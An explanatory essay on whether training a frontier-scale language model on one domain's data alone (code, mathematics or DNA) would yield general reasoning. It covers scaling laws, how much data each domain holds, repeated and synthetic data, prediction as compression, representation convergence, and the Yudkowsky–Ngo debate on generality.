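# Whether frontier-scale training on one domain's data alone would yield general reasoning

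## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in an enormous mixture of web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. Models built this way can now work through long problems in mathematics, programming and many other subjects. How much of that ability depends on the mixture is an open question. One way to settle it would be to train a model as large as today's biggest on a single kind of data, such as code, mathematics or DNA, and test whether it can reason about anything else.

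Nobody has reported a frontier-scale training run on one domain's data alone. Smaller experiments exist, but they measure different things under similar names, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Prediction, loss and scaling laws

A model reads its data as a sequence of tokens, each of which can be a fragment of a word, a mathematical symbol or a single DNA letter. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, also known as weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error. If the model gave the right token probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, or about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, usually from documents kept out of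 training, and a lower average is better.

This stage is pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence it produces. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A model pretrained only on code and then post-trained on physics questions has seen two domains, so a strict version of the thought experiment has to keep both stages within one domain.

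A model's loss depends on the data used to measure it. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models. As Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the company measured them on held-out data from its own codebase, so they show how well the models predict OpenAI's code, and anything else only indirectly. Comparing losses between domains can also be misleading. DNA has four letters, so a model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among them has a loss of $\ln 4$ per letter, or 1.39. By the estimate below, that is lower than the best loss any model could reach on one large collection of ordinary text.

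The estimate comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

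The original fit was faulty because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from the published plot and refitted them, getting $E$ = 1.817, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $\alpha$ = 0.348 and $\beta$ = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms add up to 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling the data would cut only the last term, by 22%. Most of the loss is the constant $E$, which no increase in model size or data would reduce.

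*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this formula, though easy to interpret, often fits worse than its rivals and lacks theoretical support. A more important limit for single-domain training is that a scaling law applies only to the kind of data used to fit it, as *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) stresses. Even if a code model's loss on code falls smoothly as training scales up, that curve gives no information about the model's loss on English.

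### The hypothetical run

Frontier scale here means between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, roughly what today's leading models take to train. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, this range is enough to train a model of 290 to 910 billion parameters on 6 to 18 trillion tokens. Developers often go far past that ratio because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A single-domain run with a ratio that high would need even more data.

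The run would start from random weights and spend its whole frontier-scale compute budget on one domain. Existing experiments have been much smaller. The largest code-only model that Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion parameters and took $10^{21}$ operations, a ten-thousandth of the low end of frontier scale.

A domain is one kind of data with its own subject and form, but a dataset can be more or less pure. Programmers write comments and name variables in English, and they keep documentation next to the program. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) report that Markdown files, which people use mostly for documentation, make up 4.4% of their 240-billion-character collection of "non-Python code". That is around 10 billion characters, compared with 24 billion in the entire natural-language corpus used in the same experiments. The text corpus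 also contained some Python, and the paper has an appendix on whether that mattered.

Removing the comments and surrounding explanation leaves pure code. Notebooks and question-and-answer pages, which alternate code with explanation, are mixed code and text and much closer to ordinary web data. A mathematics paper is largely prose. If a code-trained model answers a question in English, it may have learned English from the comments, so a positive result of that kind is hard to interpret unless the experimenters say what they removed. The DNA sequences used to train the genome model Evo 2 contain no human language, so language learned from the training data could not explain a genome model's success.

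### Three tests of general reasoning

General reasoning here means solving, or quickly learning, multi-step problems in domains absent from training. Experimenters have three ways to look for it.

The zero-shot test gives the model problems from another domain, with no examples and no further training. In a version of this test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models on six datasets, some entirely code and others with no code, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and academic subjects. They preferred loss to accuracy because accuracy can stay at chance level while loss is already falling. For some pairs of domains, though, the zero-shot test is almost meaningless. A model trained only on genomes has seen no English, so failing an English riddle shows that it can't read English, not whether it can reason.

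The in-context test puts examples of a new rule into the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The best-known examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different logic so that no one can prepare for it. The format's advantage for testing single-domain models is that an experimenter can rewrite the examples in whatever symbols the model was trained on, such as turning a grid puzzle into a string of DNA letters.

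Both failure and success on the in-context test can be misleading. ARC presupposes notions of objects, counting and simple geometry that small children already have, and Chollet grants that a system without them starts at a disadvantage. A genome model could therefore fail because it lacks the concept of an object. Even carefully built fixed puzzle sets become open to overfitting once training data expands to target them, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced an interactive successor. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems, which the usual scoring does not check.

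The fine-tuning test trains the model further on a new domain and compares it with a fresh model of the same size. Hernandez and colleagues did this with text and Python. They expressed the benefit of pretraining as "effective data transferred", meaning the extra Python that a model starting from random weights would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model of 40 million parameters that had seen 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a related quantity to the loss after $p$ steps of pretraining and $f$ examples of fine-tuning:

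$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

The constant $G$ is the transfer gap. More pretraining shrinks the term beside it but does not change $G$, so if the gap is large, the model will need plenty of data from the new domain no matter how long it trained on the old one.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random weights for every ARC puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of the original ARC's evaluation set. It has no earlier training to transfer and no knowledge for answering zero-shot questions. Because it works by changing its weights, its score is not evidence of in-context learning either, even though researchers use these puzzles to test for it. Conversely, a model that has absorbed thousands of solved exercises from web pages might do well zero-shot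 but be unable to learn a newly invented rule.

Results can reverse even within the fine-tuning test. When Python data was scarce, pretraining on text greatly helped Hernandez and colleagues' models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models, at one million parameters, did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining had left the weights in a state from which further training could not fully recover. They leave open whether large models would behave the same way. A claim that training on code "improves reasoning" therefore means little without the name of the test, the amount of new data and the comparison model.

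### Skill and generality

The choice of test reflects an older dispute about what intelligence is, for which Chollet's 2019 paper is the usual reference. Chollet separates skill, or performance at a given task, from generality, the ability to acquire new skills at tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew in advance. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar those tasks are.

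A high score can therefore mislead, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it generalise better. They can build in knowledge by hand, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or they can add data. Chollet illustrates the effect of adding data with a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. The table generalises a little, but how far depends entirely on its rule for what counts as near, and adding entries does not change that rule. With unlimited data, the table will cover any video game densely enough to play it well, but it will be no better at anything else. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of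 its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

By this argument, a frontier-scale run on code would use more training to build skill in one domain than anyone has used before, so even excellent programming scores would not be evidence of generality.

The weak point of this argument is the lookup table, because its rule for nearness is fixed, while a neural network learns its own and could learn a better one from more data. If training on trillions of tokens of code led a network to represent a scheduling program and a wedding seating plan as versions of the same problem, then more data would increase generality as well as skill. Chollet judged the deep learning models of 2019 to be much like the table. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly, but wanted this measured directly, not inferred from high scores.

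Seven years later, Chollet and colleagues say that AI reasoning systems have some ability to handle new problems, but that this ability is still tied to knowledge. They argue that AI can reliably automate a domain if the pretraining data covers it well enough and there is a way to check the answers. This suggests that a model trained only on code would reason well about code and badly about other subjects. However, their evidence comes from systems trained on broad data, so applying it to a model trained on a single domain is an extrapolation.

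Chollet's definition also gives a reason to prefer in-context and fine-tuning tests to zero-shot scores. These tests measure how many examples a model needs to learn something new, which is closer to measuring efficiency, though like zero-shot scores they leave out how much pretraining the model had. Chollet also defines generality relative to a range of tasks, in practice the ones that humans care about, so a genome model might generalise widely across biological sequences and still count as narrow.

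## Whether one domain holds enough data for frontier-scale training

### How many tokens the run would need

The number of tokens in a training run follows from the compute budget and the size of the model. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two go on making the prediction and four on working out how each parameter should change. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens therefore takes $C = 6ND$ operations. If $r$ is the number of tokens per parameter, so that $D = rN$, then

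$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}} \qquad\qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

At 20 tokens per parameter, a frontier-scale run uses the 6 to 18 trillion tokens estimated earlier. At 100 tokens per parameter, it uses 13 to 41 trillion, and a model trained on 41 trillion tokens has only 0.4 trillion parameters.

In many current models, each token passes through only part of the network, and $N$ counts only the parameters that each token uses. The best ratio for these models may be higher than 20.

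The figure of $10^{26}$ may also be too low for the largest runs. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the limit Kaplan gave for most of this year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that the company's next big pretraining run will take $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, and that around 60 tokens per parameter is best for a model that uses an eighth of its network at a time. On those guesses, the run would need about 120 trillion tokens. These are one commenter's estimates, but they indicate that the data requirement is rising.

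### What the existing corpora hold

Most public code is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. The Stack v3, a copy of GitHub from August 2025, contains 113.7 terabytes of source code from 224 million projects. The part meant for training is 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face.

Earlier versions had far fewer training tokens, roughly 200 billion in 2022 and 550 billion in 2024, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. The training set therefore grew ninefold between the second and third versions, while the raw collection grew by only 70%, so most of the new tokens must have come from keeping a larger share of the code. There isn't much room to increase that share further. At the same number of bytes per token, the entire raw collection would come to about 35 trillion tokens, still short of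 41 trillion.

Much of the raw collection is also of little use. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps for turning an archive into training data: identifying the language, checking licences, removing machine-generated and sensitive files, and deleting near-duplicates. Deleting near-duplicates matters a lot for code because programmers copy files and whole libraries between projects, a redundancy that *daVinci-LLM* (2026) calls "pervasive". The developers of the Ling models had 2.7 trillion tokens of source code in 660 programming languages after removing duplicates, but rated only 600 billion of those as top quality (*Every Activation Boosted*, 2025).

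Software Heritage, a much bigger archive that preserves the world's source code and its history, holds over 27 billion unique source files from more than 420 million projects, in about two petabytes of compressed data (Zacchiroli, 2026). But "unique" only means that no two files are identical, so the archive gains another unique file when a programmer corrects a single line. A large part of those two petabytes is therefore probably the same programs at different stages of editing. However, none of these public collections includes the code that companies keep private, which could be substantial.

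Other domains differ widely in how much data they have. MegaMath, an open mathematics corpus released in 2025, has about 370 billion tokens, including some code and synthetic text. OpenGenome2, the collection of DNA sequences behind Evo 2, has roughly 9 trillion letters, each a token. The table shows how many times a model would have to read each corpus to get enough tokens for a frontier-scale run.

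| Corpus | Tokens | Passes for $10^{25}$ operations, 20 tokens per parameter | Passes for $10^{26}$, 20 per parameter | Passes for $10^{26}$, 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3 (code) | 4.9 trillion | 1.2 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Ling source code | 2.7 trillion | 2.1 | 6.8 | 15 |
| Ling source code, top quality | 0.6 trillion | 10 | 30 | 68 |
| MegaMath (mathematics) | 0.37 trillion | 16 | 49 | 110 |
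| OpenGenome2 (DNA) | 9 trillion | 0.6 | 2 | 4.5 |

Code and DNA come close to supplying enough data for the run, but mathematics falls far short. The DNA figure somewhat overstates how much data is available, because each DNA letter carries at most two bits, while a token of code covers about three characters. There is also no particular reason to expect a ratio found in experiments on text to suit DNA. Archives of raw sequencing data are far larger than OpenGenome2, but they cover the same genomes many times.

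These shortages look less severe when compared with ordinary web text. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from 15 trillion tokens of English web pages and had 3.7 trillion left, fewer than The Stack v3 contains. Developers can get more data by combining domains. Even JetBrains's programming model, Mellum2, was trained on a 10.6-trillion-token mixture of web text, code and mathematics, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

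### Whether code needs more data than text

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text, and there is some evidence that code needs much more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models from random weights on GitHub code. The models had between 0.2 and 3.8 billion parameters and read between 2 and 128 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues measured each model's loss on a company's private codebase, to make sure that the test code wasn't in the training data. Fitting the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text gave

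$$L(N,D) = 0.219 + \frac{534}{N^{0.485}} + \frac{76.1}{D^{0.298}}$$

The exponent on $D$ is much smaller than the exponent on $N$, so as a run grows, the error from limited model size shrinks faster than the error from limited data. The best use of extra compute therefore shifts towards more data. For text the two exponents are nearly equal, which is why a single ratio of $D$ to $N$ works at every scale.

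Luo and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, called Farseer, in which the exponents change with model size. It predicted that 150 tokens per parameter would be best for a run of $5.36 \times 10^{21}$ operations. They tested this by training three more models on that budget. The loss was lowest at 150 tokens per parameter (0.2538), compared with 0.2568 at 20 and 0.2585 at 424. They attribute this to repetition in code, because a model learns the common patterns early and then has to read an enormous number of tokens to come across anything new.

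At $10^{26}$ operations, the formula above would give about 90 billion parameters and 190 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times the size of The Stack v3. I wouldn't take the token count literally when planning a run, because it extends the fit to almost 20,000 times the compute of the largest test, and Luo and colleagues say the fitted values depend on their setup.

The optimum is also fairly flat. Moving from 150 tokens per parameter to 20 raised the loss by only 1.2%, so a developer who is short of data can train a larger model on fewer tokens. With $10^{26}$ operations and one pass over 4.9 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.232, compared with 0.226 for a run with unlimited code. This small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, since the formula also gives 0.232 for a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations that has all the code it can use. By that measure,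 the shortage of data would waste about 97% of the compute.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found instead that the best model size for a given compute budget was roughly the same on all six of their datasets, including the one made up entirely of code. They also paired models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets, and found that a rising curve predicted one model's loss from the other's. This explains the result, because if two losses always rise and fall together, the model size that minimises one must also minimise the other.

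The two results conflict even at the same scale. The largest budget in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' main experiments was $4.84 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The best model at that budget had around 750 million parameters, which works out to 14 tokens per parameter. The same budget is well within the range Luo and colleagues tested, and their formula gives 350 million parameters and 65 tokens per parameter for it.

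One possible reason is the choice of test data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared losses on the same kind of data that each model was trained on, while Luo and colleagues used code from a private company. Training on a wider range of public code might help more with unfamiliar code than with code like the training data. The shape of the curve could also matter. It rescales the error from model size and the error from limited data together, so it can't describe a dataset on which loss falls quickly with model size but slowly with more data. And because the optimum is flat, a small error in the fit can greatly change the estimated best model size. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call their result a strong conclusion and say that it may not hold for other pairs of datasets.

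A third set of experiments supports Luo and colleagues. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models on seven programming languages, one language at a time. The best balance between parameters and tokens varied substantially, with Python needing more data than Rust. If the balance differs between two programming languages, it would be surprising if it were the same for code and English.

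Luo and colleagues tested whether adding English can make up for a shortage of code. They repeated all 117 of their code-only runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% natural language, and again with the proportions reversed. For a model of about 32 million parameters, both mixtures gave a lower loss on code than pure code did when there were fewer than 40 tokens of code per parameter. The mixture with more code kept its advantage up to nearly 300 tokens per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code gave a lower loss than either mixture at every ratio of code tokens to parameters.

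The evidence that adding English helps small models is weaker than the evidence that it hurts larger ones. The smallest model that Luo and colleagues trained had 200 million parameters, and the results for 32 million come from extending the fitted curves downwards. The larger models trained on both code and English did worse than those trained on code alone, even though they had read the same amount of code and the English as well. A large model trained only on code therefore loses nothing at predicting code by leaving English out, as long as there is enough code. These experiments didn't test whether the English helped with anything else.

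### What a second reading is worth

If fresh data runs out, a developer can train on the same data again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh data. Each pass after that helps less, until further repetition adds almost nothing.

Code models were already training on repeated data in 2024. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the StarCoder2 models trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens. Their training set was only about four times the size of the original StarCoder's, so they must have trained on most of it several times.

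Four passes over The Stack v3 come to almost 20 trillion tokens. That is enough for a run of $10^{26}$ operations at 20 tokens per parameter, so on favourable assumptions there is already enough public code for a frontier-scale run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the run would take more than eight passes, and the extra passes would help noticeably less. Mathematics would need around 50 passes even at 20 tokens per parameter, far beyond the point where repetition helps.

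Liu and colleagues looked at heavier repetition, using web text. They compared two models of 850 million parameters. One read the best 5% of the data about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two did equally well early in training, but the first then improved more slowly and finished with a worse loss, even though more of its training came from the best pages. Liu and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. If a document contains an amount of information $I$, then after $T$ readings a language model has learned

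$$I\,(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the size of the language model. Each reading adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed $I$. Their full version also adjusts for the length of the run. With it, they predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15%.

Ordinary scaling laws did worse. Liu and colleagues fitted one to small models trained on repeated data, and it predicted more improvement in larger models than actually occurred. Small trial runs could therefore lead planners to expect too much from a full-sized single-domain run.

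Yang and colleagues compared repeating data with adding variety. They trained one model twice on 64 billion tokens of a single programming language. They trained another once on the same tokens and 64 billion tokens of a second language, so both models trained on 128 billion tokens in total. For six of the seven languages tested, adding any of the other languages gave a lower loss on the first language than repeating its data.

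The largest gain came from combining Java with C#, a similar language, which lowered the loss from 0.903 to 0.718. A bad baseline may explain part of that gain. Yang and colleagues rank Java among the easiest languages to predict, and JavaScript is supposed to be harder, yet the model that read Java twice had a far higher loss than the one that read JavaScript twice (0.542). The other gains they report for JavaScript and TypeScript were much smaller, about 0.02 to 0.03.

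Python was the exception. Adding Java helped it slightly, but adding any of the other five languages was slightly worse than repeating the Python data. So repeating the right data can still work better than adding new data of a different kind. For most languages, though, once a training run has used all the data in one language, adding another would work better than repeating the first, and the data would still all be code.

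### Data that a domain can make for itself

Some domains can produce new data without human authors, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model can write thousands of attempted proofs, and the developer can train on the ones that pass. Code can be checked in a similar way. A model writes a function, the computer runs it on test inputs, and only functions with the right outputs go into the training set. Tests are weaker than proofs, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In games, a model can play against a copy of itself, and the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting with only the rules.

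Genomes have no such checker. A model can generate any number of DNA sequences, but testing whether one would work in a living cell takes a laboratory experiment.

Generating data also uses compute. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation adds a modest amount of compute if most attempts pass. If only one in ten passes, each surviving token takes 20 operations per parameter to write, or 26 including training. With $10^{26}$ operations and 20 tokens per parameter, a run that generated all its data at that rate could train on about 9 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion.

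Developers already add a lot of synthetic code to their corpora, but a strict single-domain run would exclude much of it. The Ling developers produced 300 billion extra tokens by rephrasing existing code. Mellum2's synthetic data includes program summaries, task descriptions and educational explanations, all of which mix code with natural language. If the model that generates the data was trained on web text, some of what it learned there will end up in the data, and the new model will no longer have learned from code alone. In a strict version of the experiment, the model would have to generate its own data or get it from another model trained only on code.

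A more serious limitation is that a checker tests whether an answer is correct, not whether the problem offers anything new to learn. There are about $10^{40}$ sums of two 20-digit numbers, and a computer can check any of them, but a model that has learned to add gains nothing from reading more. Renaming the variables in a program produces new text but the same program. Self-play can generate millions of different chess games, but they all use the same board and the same six kinds of piece.

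The number of distinct tasks in the data therefore depends on who or what sets the problems. A generator could search for problems that the current model fails, or combine old problems into harder ones, and in mathematics and programming it would have no obvious limit. But a model trained on one domain would choose problems based on what it already knew, and the checking process would not push it towards unfamiliar ones. Tasks are harder to count than tokens, and a corpus of 40 trillion machine-written tokens could supply the whole training run while adding very little to the variety of what the model had to learn.

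## What predicting one domain's data forces a model to learn

Code or DNA could supply enough tokens for a frontier-scale run, but perhaps not many distinct tasks. How much that matters depends on what a model must learn to predict the tokens well. One reason to expect general ability is that a general method is often the most efficient way to predict a lot of data. Another is that people write programs and proofs, so a model that predicted them perfectly would have to model human thinking.

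### Prediction as compression

Addition is a simple example. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. Column addition needs only 200 facts (the result of adding any two digits, with or without a carry) and a rule for moving from one column to the next. For numbers below 10,000, the table grows to 100 million entries, but column addition still uses the same 200 facts. A model with limited capacity that has to predict many sums will do better by learning the procedure than by memorizing the table.

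Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, express the general idea in terms of file size. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A predictor can form part of such a program, because when it gives the right answer a high probability, a few extra bits are enough to recover that answer. For $n$ questions $X$ with answers $Y$, and a predictor $p$ with average loss $\mathrm{CE}$, they show that

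$$\frac{K(Y\mid X)}{n} \le \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}$$

Here $K(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the questions into the answers, and $c$ is a small constant. The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to correct the predictor's mistakes, and the second is the number needed to write down the predictor, divided among all the answers.

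Compression doesn't always favour general methods. A special rule that takes 1,000 bits to store and saves 10 bits per use reduces the total size once it has been used more than 100 times. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, a vast number of special rules would be used that often. The best compression of GitHub would therefore combine general procedures with an enormous store of facts about particular libraries and file formats. Ordinary training also does little to penalise a long predictor, so a preference for short procedures has to come mostly from the network itself.

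Goldblum and colleagues found that language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates the sequence, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights were far more likely to produce strings that repeat a short block than irregular ones, and this bias was stronger in pretrained GPT-2 models.

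A model trained only on code would presumably have this preference too. But an untrained network also has it, so the preference can't be enough for general reasoning. Another of their experiments has a similar limit. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well, although they were designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of these tables.

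Goldblum and colleagues use these results to argue that each field doesn't need its own learning method. People often conclude that it does from one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which says that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. They reply that almost all of those problems are random noise, while real data has simple structure. That is a good reason to expect one network design to work in many domains. However, they trained a new network for each table, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on one domain can handle another.

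They also point out a limit on the preference for simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not how long it takes to run. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation per token, so some short procedures take too long for it to run. It may instead learn a shortcut that works on familiar cases and fails on others.

### Whether models of different data converge

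Single-domain training can produce general ability only if something learned in one domain carries over to others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect this. A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The paper argues that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when one was trained only on images and another only on text, because all the data comes from the same world.

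In their account, each added task rules out some representations that would have worked without it, so few representations work for a model that can do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and their bias toward simple solutions keeps them from learning complicated ones unique to each model.

Huh and colleagues tested this with images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed its nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score was the fraction of neighbours the two lists had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

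At first sight this is encouraging for single-domain training, since many of the models had seen only one kind of data. But the pictures and the text covered an enormous range of subjects, and largely the same ones. The mathematical version of the argument depends on this. It assumes that every observation, whether a picture or a word, corresponds to exactly one event in the world. For a model that learns which observations tend to occur close together, the similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ then settles, up to a constant, at

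$$K(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

This value is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Pictures and words record the same events, so they give the same values. A collection of genomes and a newspaper archive record very different events, so the argument gives no reason to expect models of them to agree.

Huh and colleagues say their argument holds only for systems trained to do well at many tasks. A system with one purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. A large code corpus contains many tasks, so it partly meets this condition. They also expect a model trained on one kind of data to adapt easily to another, not to make sense of it immediately. If they are right, a code model could fail every zero-shot test outside code and still do well after fine-tuning.

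Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their results suggest that some of the measured agreement may be spurious, because larger models offer more room for chance correlations. The same paper argues that the remaining evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that researchers haven't specified exactly what is supposed to converge. The more modest claim would be enough for some transfer between domains, but only where the same structures are useful in both.

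### The people behind the data

The argument from human authorship would apply even if models learned different things from different domains. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor each product. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a typing error depends on the habits of the person typing. Yudkowsky cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

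Yudkowsky was writing about models trained on internet text, but much of his argument also applies to code and proofs. What a programmer writes next depends on what the program is for, which mistakes the programmer tends to make, and how far along the work is. In a payroll program, it also depends on tax rules. A perfect predictor would have to account for all of this, even if the training data contained no comments.

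However, only the parts of a programmer's thinking that affect the code would help a model predict it. A programmer may be good at calming an angry customer or planning a wedding, but those abilities have little effect on how they write a sorting function. Finished code and published proofs also leave out much of the reasoning behind them, because authors delete failed attempts before sharing their work. A model trained on them therefore has to predict the result without seeing many of the steps that led to it.

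The larger problem is that no real model predicts perfectly. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, critics objected that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a limited system will reach. Defenders replied that the essay makes the narrower point that training continues to reward improvement after a model has reached human ability. That seems right, but it means only that human ability doesn't limit what prediction could teach. It doesn't guarantee that a model will get anywhere near human ability.

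For example, a model can't find a number's prime factors with the computation it has for each token if the factors are large. For most digits of the first factor, the best it can do is spread its probability almost evenly over the ten possible digits, which gives a loss of about $\ln 10$, or 2.3. More training data won't help, because no method the model could learn would find the factors with so little computation. Likewise, if a mathematician spent weeks on one step of a proof, the model may do no better than guess among plausible continuations.

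A model can be trained to predict DNA in the same way as human text. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that is quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes prediction as one objective for language, code, images and game states. Mutation, natural selection and the chemistry of cells produce genomes, so a perfect model of DNA would contain a great deal of biology. But it would have no human reasoning to model, because no person wrote the data.

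Any general ability in a genome model would have to come from practice at inferring rules from context, and there is some evidence that one such model learns in context. This gives less reason to expect general reasoning than human-written data does, since the rules in genomes could all be biological rules of one kind.

### Whether skill at hard problems is already general

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated how much an AI system that is very good at one hard intellectual task must have in common with one that can do almost anything. Ngo later wrote up his side in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), which includes Yudkowsky's comments.

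Ngo's first evidence is the history of AI. People once thought of chess as the height of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost anything else. Systems that were nowhere near general also mastered Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. In Chollet's terms, these systems had skill without generality. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI had surpassed humans at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science.

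Yudkowsky thought that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. As an analogy, he said that leaving blue cars out of the training wouldn't be enough to produce a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because almost everything involved in driving one also applies to the other. In the debate he gave the example of humans, whose ancestors evolved to make stone tools and deal with one another, and whose brains turned out to be capable of mathematics.

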